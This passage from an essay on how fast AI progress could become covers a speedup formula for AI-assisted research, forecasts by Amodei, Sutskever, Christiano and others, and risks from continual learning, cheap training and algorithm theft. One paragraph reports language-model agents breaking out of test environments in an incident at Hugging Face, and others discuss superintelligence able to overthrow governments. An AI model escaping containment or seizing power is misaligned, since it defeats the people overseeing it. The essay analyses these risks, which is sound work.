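But small experiments can mislead. Patel asked how SSI would recognise the next transformer among 50 ideas without testing them at the scale that larger companies can afford. The transformer gained support as it kept working with more compute. In one study, training on cellular grids lost its advantage as the amount of text grew. An automatic score also favours small improvements to the existing approach. A system designed only to lower next-token loss may never test a learner that doesn't predict tokens.

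The gain in speed depends on how much of the work AI can do. Amodei estimated in February that coding models made work at Anthropic 15 to 20 percent faster overall, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Doing 60 percent of the work ten times as fast makes the whole job 2.2 times as fast. Even if that 60 percent took no time, the whole job would be only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest and wait for experiments to finish. Amodei makes the same point when he says progress will speed up as companies remove the remaining obstacles one by one.

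Forecasts from late 2026 are more dramatic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects from internal results that AI will be improving itself within a few years. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Neither forecast requires a person to find a new learning algorithm first. Both men know the field well from the inside, but outsiders can't check the internal results Pachocki relies on.

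### How sudden progress would be

Amodei expects smooth but steep growth. He thinks people will get some warning of each generation of models from the one before, and that progress needs large data centres that governments can find and regulate. The time available could still be short if his guess of one to three years is right.

Sutskever estimates that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. During 2025, he came to put more weight on releasing AI in stages, because people struggle to prepare for something they haven't seen. However, a system that learns on the job complicates safety testing, because it will soon differ from the version that developers tested before release. Thousands of copies could also learn different jobs and pool what they learn, which Patel thinks might amount to superintelligence even without a better algorithm. But Sutskever suggests that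 it may be hard to give AI reliable values because it generalises poorly. If so, a better learning method could make AI safer as well as more capable.

He also argues that SSI doesn't need the most computing power to prove its ideas, though more would help it build the best system. The company has been acquiring more. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that it gained access to Nvidia's new platform in July 2026. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview and $7 billion by August 2026, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near.

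Byrnes's scenario leaves the least time for safety research. If one graphics card is enough for such a system, limits on chips and inspections of data centres would do little, and researchers would have to know how to make the system safe before anyone built it. The interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* puts his estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent. Sutton and Javed's target raises a similar difficulty for regulators, because they want a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power of a dim light bulb.

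LeCun draws the opposite conclusion about danger. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blames incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face on "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and considers them entirely preventable. Better containment would surely have helped, but the agents involved were language models, so a system doesn't have to understand the physical world to cause harm. If LeCun is right that world models would be more capable, they would also be harder to contain.

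The most abrupt case combines these views. If automated researchers at a large company discovered an algorithm that needed only the 3 × 10^23 operations of a human lifetime, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could complete that training in about two hours. The company could immediately run the new algorithm in data centres it had built for less efficient ones.

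Such a discovery could also change who leads. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by about four months, and Patel attributes this short lag to how easily rivals can copy data through public services. They can't copy an algorithm that way, although it would be far easier to steal than a data centre. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the results partway through, and a company that saw its models going wrong would no longer be able to slow down.
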